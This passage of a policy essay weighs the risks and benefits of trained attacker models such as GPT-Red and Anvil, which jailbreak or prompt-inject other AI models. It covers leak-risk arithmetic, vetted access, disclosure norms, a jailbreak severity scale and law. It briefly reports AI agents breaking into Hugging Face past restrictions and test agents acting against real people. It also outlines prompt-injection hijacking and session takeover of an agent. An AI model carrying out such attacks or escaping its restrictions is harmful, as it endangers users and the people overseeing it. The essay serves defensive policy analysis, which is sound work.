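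A leak would also hurt some of these companies more than others. The small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained already succeeds within ten tries in 95.4% of test cases against one of DeepSeek's models, so a stolen tool could add at most 4.6 percentage points on that test. Against one of Google's Gemini models, the same attacker succeeds in 21.8% of cases, so a stronger one could add up to 78 points. The weakest products would still be the easiest to attack after a leak, but successful attacks could increase most at companies whose products resist public attackers and have never faced one like GPT-Red. Customers may be trusting those products with more sensitive work because the products have resisted attacks so far.

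A developer that builds such an attacker on the grounds that a rival will do so anyway still adds to the risk, because every additional attacker is one more that someone could steal. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing theirs, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23% (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse for publishing risky research. They say that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and the same test is useful for developers here.

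### Why attack a guarded model at all?

Instead of defeating safeguards, criminals could use a model that has few. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers. In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave specific offensive help for 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. An automated judge scored the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Oathout and colleagues expect attackers to switch to a more permissive model when one refuses them.

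Some attackers still choose the guarded model. Oathout and colleagues cite a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on eight months of further attempts to misuse Claude. These attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, so they presumably thought Claude would do the job better.

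The advantage of jailbreaking a guarded model is the gap in ability between it and the best model that would help without a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, an average rise of about 20 percentage points a year. If open-weight models trailed guarded ones by six months at that pace, a jailbroken model would complete about 10 percentage points more of these tasks than an open-weight one. Even a modest gap can matter, because an attack on a company's network takes many steps. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 90% raises its chance of completing ten in a row from 11% to 35%.

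The advantage a criminal gains from a jailbreak is also temporary. Once open-weight models match the guarded model's present ability, the criminal no longer needs to jailbreak it. A stolen tool that can break each new release would keep restoring the advantage.

None of this applies to prompt injection, because the criminal can't choose which model to attack. If a company's assistant runs on GPT-5.6, someone who wants the files that assistant can open has to hijack GPT-5.6. An open-weight model with no refusals can help write the attack, but it has no access to those files. The availability of permissive models is therefore little reassurance about the harm someone could do with GPT-Red, though it is a much better reason not to worry about an attacker that only extracts information that models refuse to give.

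### Counting what a leak would cost

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker model finds 100 weaknesses in its developer's products, and criminals would have found 20 of them on their own. If the developer's fixes work for 80% of the weaknesses, they stop criminals from exploiting 16 of those 20. Fixing the 80 weaknesses that criminals would not have found prevents no harm in this example.

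Suppose someone steals the attacker and it exposes 80 open weaknesses in many companies' products, 40 of which criminals exploit but otherwise would not have. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 40, or two exploited weaknesses, compared with a gain of 16. For the developer's decision, the expected loss would equal the gain at a leak risk of 16 ÷ 40, or 40%.

This seemingly reassuring result depends heavily on how many weaknesses criminals would find by themselves. In the example, they would find a fifth of the 80 open weaknesses, or 16, without the leak, and the leak leads them to exploit 40 of the remaining 64. The next table keeps that proportion of five in eight and changes only the share that criminals would find alone.

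| Share criminals would find alone | Exploits that fixes prevent | Extra exploits after a leak | Leak risk at which gain and loss are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 49 | 3% |
| 5% | 4 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | None: the gain is larger even if a leak is certain |

If the rediscovery rate is 2%, a 5% leak risk is already too high. An attacker that found only weaknesses nobody else would find would prevent no misuse, and it would help a thief most. To be worth building, machine attackers have to find weaknesses that the company's own testers miss but criminals would find. A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for building them because it makes the fixes more valuable and a leak less harmful. As cheap attackers spread, criminals will find more weaknesses themselves, so the case should get stronger.

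The case for building the attacker is weaker if human testers and bug bounties would have caught 10 of the 16 weaknesses anyway. The attacker would then deserve credit for only six, and the break-even risk would fall to 15%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no way to weigh benefits against risks. Anyone who adds the benefits should count them as the method counts risks, by comparison with what would have happened without the tool.

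The gains and losses also fall on different people. Suppose that 30 of the 40 extra exploits hit other companies' customers. A developer that cared only about its own customers would compare a gain of 16 with a loss of 10, and would build the attacker even if it were certain to leak. When everyone's losses are counted, the highest acceptable chance of a leak is still 40%. Developers therefore have too little reason to spend money on preventing leaks unless someone holds them responsible for the harm to other companies' customers.

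A more basic fault of counting weaknesses is that it gives a discounted vending machine item the same weight as usable help with a biological weapon. If one of the 40 weaknesses exploited after a leak does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, the loss from a leak rises from 40 to 1,039. At a 5% risk, the expected loss is then about 52, more than three times the gain, and the break-even risk falls from 40% to 1.5%.

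The same calculation can also come out in favour of building. If the catastrophic weakness is instead among the 16 that the developer's fixes stop criminals from exploiting, the gain rises to 1,015, which would outweigh an ordinary leak even if that leak were certain. One weakness out of the 100 can therefore decide the comparison almost by itself, in either direction. The developer can fix the worst weaknesses in its own products first, but it can't fix those in another company's products.

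Simple counting is therefore a better guide for GPT-Red than for Anvil. Some of the thefts and hijackings that GPT-Red makes possible would be very damaging, but many would do roughly similar amounts of damage. One of Anvil's biology jailbreaks, if misused, could do more damage than everything else on the list. For an attacker like Anvil, a developer needs to estimate whether criminals would have found the most dangerous jailbreaks anyway, and whether those jailbreaks would also work on a model the developer can't fix.

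## Who may use attacker models and see what they find

A stolen attacker model would do the most damage to companies that had never been able to test their products against it. Its developer could let those companies use the model, or at least tell them what it has found, but either step would give criminals another way to get the attacks. Developers' choices have ranged from near-total secrecy to free downloads.

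### From closed to open

GPT-Red is not a product and OpenAI will not release it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding it to keep its skills away from people who hijack AI agents. The method is less secret than the model, since Wallace and colleagues describe the training in detail. OpenAI's announcement also includes a complete example of an attack, which GPT-5.1 obeyed and GPT-5.6 resisted. Choosing an attack that the newest model resists limits the danger, but it doesn't help anyone whose product still runs on an older one. Anthropic likewise uses Anvil on its own safeguards and has published a technical account of the results.

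The government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), bring their own methods of attack, and the companies give them access to the targets. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave the British team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal policies on biological misuse. OpenAI also let the team read the reasoning of the models that monitor ChatGPT, and switched off individual defences so that the team could test the others separately. Anthropic showed both institutes the scores that its filters gave each request, the same information that helps Anvil. Both companies' accounts date from September 2025, well before either announced its attacker, so they are evidence about sharing targets but not about lending attackers.

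Anyone can download garak, a scanner maintained by Nvidia that sends known kinds of attack to a model and reports which ones work. HackAgent, the toolkit that Franco (2026) used to test Anthropic's models, goes further by running an attacker model against a target with a jailbreak method the user chooses, then scoring the replies and logging every attempt. Both tools offer convenient versions of methods that are already public, and neither comes with anything like GPT-Red's trained parameters.

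| Arrangement | Who runs the attacker | Who sees the attacks | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only: GPT-Red, Anvil | The developer | The developer, and sometimes the owner of a system it broke | Results, the method in outline or in detail, a few examples |
| Government testing: UK AISI, CAISI | Government staff, with their own methods | The testers and the target's developer | General descriptions of weaknesses and fixes |
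| Vetted customers: OpenAI's Daybreak Red, a hacking model | Approved security teams | The customer | Test scores and the conditions of access |
| Partial publication: one UK AISI attack method | UK AISI | UK AISI and the developers it warned | The main idea, without attack text or code |
| Open tools: garak, HackAgent | Anyone | Whoever runs the tool | All of the software |

### What restricted hacking models suggest about vetting

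A developer could also give customers it trusts access to an attacker model. The closest comparison is the restricted models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to security professionals. These models break into software rather than defeat another model's safeguards, but their developers must also decide whom to trust.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI added two tiers to its Daybreak programme, both limited to approved users. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defensive work, uses GPT-5.6 Sol with some of the usual system-level restrictions removed. Teams that do advanced vulnerability research, write exploits or carry out red teaming can apply for Daybreak Red, which uses a specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

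Much of what a Red customer gains is that the model rarely refuses. 雷峰网's *为了「自我锤炼」，OpenAI 造了一个攻击力极强的「AI 黑客」* reports an OpenAI test of requests for things like working exploits and ways around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, compared with 2.0% for the Blue version of Sol and 1.5% for ordinary Sol. It was also much better at finding new flaws in source code, but ordinary Sol did better on a hard test of exploiting known flaws with the standard limit of 300 turns. When OpenAI vets customers, it is therefore deciding who gets a model that rarely refuses as much as who gets a more skilful one. If GPT-5.6-Cyber complies as readily with requests to attack an AI model's safeguards, which these tests did not cover, its approved users already have most of what they need to build a simple attacker model.

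Organisations apply to join Daybreak through a form for enterprise customers, and OpenAI admits individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. It advises approved customers to run the model in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. When an agent requests extra permissions, the system reassesses the risk and blocks actions that look seriously destructive. A successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, followed in November, and OpenAI says it trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

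Anthropic divides its customers in a similar way. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. In its notes on the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic explains that a filter can't separate these customers because a security professional's routine requests for red teaming and penetration testing look just like a criminal's. It says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic therefore meant Fable 5 to block such requests from everyone until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

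雷峰网 reports that critics of Daybreak object that a defender's ability to simulate attacks is nearly the same as a real attacker's. They also point out that OpenAI released the model only weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The precautions for Daybreak are mainly access controls, isolation and monitoring, and those agents had just got past similar restrictions.

Few organisations need to attack a frontier model's safeguards, so in that respect a scheme like Daybreak would suit attacker models. OpenAI could get to know a few dozen AI developers and testing institutes individually. That would be far safer than the access Anthropic gave to tens of thousands of contractors.

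Authorisation is harder to establish. A bank that wants to test its network can prove that it owns the network. If the bank runs an assistant on GPT-5.6, it owns the assistant but not the model. An attack that works on its assistant may also work on hundreds of other companies' assistants, and the bank can't give permission on their behalf. It also can't retrain GPT-5.6, so it can only limit what its assistant is allowed to do and report the weakness to OpenAI. Customers like the bank still need attacker models because, as Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, points out, GPT-Red doesn't fix the problems in an agent that someone else has built on GPT.

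Isolation would also protect less. It can stop a hacking agent from reaching other people's computers, but an attacker model mainly produces text, which an approved user can read and copy out by hand. Monitoring can flag an attempt to wipe a server, but it would struggle to spot misuse in a long series of attacks on a model's safeguards, because an honest customer of such a scheme would run the same kind of attacks.

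A better scheme would restrict the target as well as the user. The customer would connect its own agent to a service run by the attacker model's owner, which would attack the agent and return a report. The customer would never operate the attacker or point it at anyone else's product. If the attacks exposed a weakness in the agent's underlying model, the report could describe the class of attack but withhold the wording until the model's developer had a fix. Red-teamers would learn less from this report than from a full transcript, but most businesses mainly need to know which of their agent's permissions to remove.

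### Telling the owner before the public

An attacker model's findings can spread more widely than the model itself, so the rules for sharing findings matter even if nobody ever shares a model. The custom in computer security is to tell the owner of a flawed system first and the public later.

OpenAI only partly followed this custom with the office vending machine, announcing the successful attack while new safeguards were still in testing. The stakes were low because the machine was in OpenAI's office. If the same weakness had affected a product with thousands of users, criminals could have learned where to look from even a general description before the fix arrived.

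In a more serious case, UK AISI developed an automated method that got past filters at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes how the institute told both companies about the method before publishing, and how both developed defences against it. The institute then published the main idea but withheld some details of the algorithm, along with all attack text and code. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method. Less skilled people would presumably need longer, although a capable AI agent might now shorten the work considerably.

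Other developers had no such early warning, so UK AISI's publication was probably the first they heard of the problem. It included practical advice to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. This is a good way to handle attacker-model findings that affect a whole industry, because the companies known to be vulnerable get time to prepare and everyone else gets a description of the defence, without anyone receiving a finished attack.

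The time a fix takes varies widely. In July 2025 CAISI began testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws in the surrounding software. They seemed harmless at first because other protections prevented their exploitation. CAISI's team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Work on biological safeguards took much longer. From May to August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain the filters. At Anthropic, one jailbreak found by government testers led to a redesign of the whole filter system.

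A single deadline for publication, as many software researchers use, would therefore work badly. It would hide the ChatGPT Agent flaws for months after the fix and might expose a weakness in a filter before its replacement was ready. An agreement that ties publication to the fix makes more sense, with a late final deadline so that a developer can't keep an embarrassing weakness secret forever.

Companies also pay for findings. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams after its public test in February 2025, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team got through all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with several different jailbreaks. Anthropic values bounties mainly for the number and variety of reports, and specialist teams for finding subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge.

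After a contest ends, companies can reuse its entries as a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The test gets easier as models improve, but it gives several companies a shared benchmark that none of their own attackers wrote.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When an attacker model finds hundreds of jailbreaks, someone has to decide which ones justify a midnight phone call to another company. Anthropic has published a draft scale, developed with its security partners, for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It runs from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade combines scores on four measures:

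- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily a criminal could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets an overall grade of 0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the four scores together set a minimum grade, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, when a narrow and unreliable jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic hopes that developers and governments will use the scale to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms.

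On the fourth measure, a jailbreak scores zero if only a trusted reporter knows it and gets the full score if it is already public. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak can therefore raise its grade even though the jailbreak hasn't changed. That seems right, and it gives a developer a principled reason to ask for silence until a fix is ready.

Attacker models make this measure harder to apply. Human testers might search for weeks and miss a jailbreak that Anvil finds in a day. An ordinary criminal would struggle to discover that jailbreak, but anyone with a comparable agent could do it easily. As such agents spread, a score based on human effort will become too low, so developers should regrade their unfixed jailbreaks periodically. The draft already does something similar for the first measure, which is judged against the tools available at the time.

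The scale also grades one technique at a time, so it has no grade for a model that can produce a new jailbreak after the developer has fixed the last one. It does not cover prompt injection as such, which is GPT-Red's speciality. Its four measures would still be a sensible start for judging an attacker model, with a fifth added for how long the model is likely to keep finding new attacks as developers fix the old ones.

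### The dispute over secrecy

People who oppose closed attackers mainly complain that outsiders can't check what the companies say and that the arrangement is unfair to smaller developers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) made the first complaint about the biology comparison, in which Anthropic released its own results without independent validation. The second complaint is that a developer with a strong attacker can repair its own products, while smaller developers don't know which of their weaknesses it could exploit.

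Defenders of secrecy can partly answer the first complaint by pointing out that outsiders can test GPT-5.6's safety by attacking it themselves, without GPT-Red. Gray Swan's benchmark did much the same. But testing the defended model reveals little about the attacker. Outsiders still can't check how many of GPT-Red's successes are false, whether it reports its work honestly, or how well OpenAI guards it. These facts matter to them because they would suffer if GPT-Red escaped or were stolen.

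Once an owner publishes an attacker model, anyone can use it, and the owner can't take it back. Supporters of openness reply that criminals can already use cheap attackers that others have built, so secrecy mostly hinders honest people. This argument is persuasive for weak attackers and weak targets, but much less so for GPT-Red.

Timing is another reason for secrecy. If OpenAI published GPT-Red's weights, a well-equipped criminal group could start attacking as soon as it had the model running. A small developer would first have to find its own model's weaknesses, then generate training data, retrain the model and persuade customers to switch. That might take months, and a company that builds on somebody else's model couldn't retrain it at all. Openness would help both kinds of company in the long run only if they survived the first few weeks of attacks.

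The two sides are also arguing about different things that a developer could release. Test questions, judge models and general methods help outsiders check a company's work and do little for a criminal. Old attacks that current models resist are moderately risky to release, since some products still run on older models. The weights of a strong trained attacker are the most dangerous to publish and the least necessary for checking results. A company can reasonably keep the weights secret, but that doesn't justify withholding its error rates.

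### Middle courses

An independent evaluator could test the attacker on its owner's computers without holding the weights. The evaluator could check a random sample of reported successes by hand, test whether the attacker stays within its limits, and try it on a target the owner hadn't chosen. This would answer much of the complaint about verification. The evaluator would need to take the precautions that Anthropic now asks of outside organisations that test its models without cyber safeguards, because an attacker model could escape from an evaluator's careless set-up as easily as from its owner's.

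Testing other companies' models on request would help with fairness. OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent for cooperation between rivals in the summer of 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. If the owner of an attacker model tested a smaller company's model, the smaller company would get a list of weaknesses, and the owner would keep the attacker to itself. But the owner would learn exactly how to break a competitor's product. It would also have little commercial reason to do the work well, and the smaller company might not be able to afford the repairs.

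A government institute could remove some of that conflict by directing the tests. UK AISI already tests the safeguards of the leading companies and keeps each one's secrets from the others. OpenAI could let it run GPT-Red remotely against the systems of any developer that asked, and only the institute and that developer would see the findings. But the institute would become an obvious target for spies. Its AI agents also acted against real people and organisations during tests in 2026, so it would need to show that it had fixed the causes before taking on this role.

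Companies could instead share the attacks their attacker models find without sharing the models themselves. In its early work on dangerous capabilities, Anthropic urged developers to share what they learned with responsible competitors and selected government agencies, so that others could add safeguards. It has also released red-teaming data for free. One dataset was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats.

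Shared attacks cost little, and a developer can use them immediately. But a fixed collection has the limits that led OpenAI to build GPT-Red, and each recipient is another place someone could steal it from. Sharing works best when the attacks are recent, the sender has already fixed the weakness they exploit, and the recipient's models have the same weakness. The sender can identify suitable recipients by asking each company to run a small sample first.

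Remote testing directed by a neutral body looks like the best of these options for a strong trained attacker. It lets smaller developers learn about their own weaknesses without giving anyone a general tool. Sharing attack data is a useful second choice because companies can start at once. It may be enough for prompted agents like Anvil, since a developer with a capable model can build its own agent.

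### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting rules for this work. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to protect both the model and the hardware that holds it. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to comply. Signatories must plan for threats from outside criminals and insiders, among others, and protect a model's parameters until they publish or securely delete them.

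The code also gives outside evaluators some protection. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their models for testing, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data. A company can normally delay publication of the findings for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing them would materially increase a serious risk. An unfixed universal jailbreak for biology could justify a longer delay.

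American researchers have less protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who persuades a model to answer a forbidden question. Companies' own rules can also leave researchers unsure which of a company's promises apply to their work. A version of Anthropic's policy for reporting security flaws excludes adversarial testing of its models, while Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address.

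Legal protection is also not enough by itself. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts while UK AISI was testing. An independent researcher who made the same attempts would probably be banned long before finding anything serious, even if they had broken no law.

The United States is moving toward outside audits of its AI companies, which made commitments on auditors in December 2026. If the audits cover models that a company never sells, an auditor could ask who can run GPT-Red, where its weights are stored and what happens to its logs.

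It is unclear whether existing rules require a company to secure an attacker model. The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and GPT-Red isn't for sale. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A regulator could argue that this exemption doesn't apply because OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train commercial products, but it would still have to show that the duties cover an internal tool.

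Another gap in the code is that its security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible for a general model, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But an attacker model can fall behind in general ability and still be unusually good at breaking safeguards. If open-weight models overtake GPT-5.5, on which OpenAI based GPT-Red, a company might claim the exemption for an attacker model that thieves would still badly want. Comparing attacker models with public attacker models could close this gap.

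Published security guidance is more flexible. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable governments. A company could apply any level to an attacker model, but would have to choose which one itself. The guidance is mostly about weights, so a company with an agent like Anvil would also need rules for the agent's logs and saved attacks, and for the accounts that can run a model without safeguards.

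Regulators also need to know that an attacker model exists. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which software compiles from news reports. GPT-Red is listed because OpenAI announced it, so a similar model that a company kept secret would not appear. A modest first step would be to require companies to tell a regulator, in confidence, about any attacker model they train at large scale, without having to reveal any attacks.
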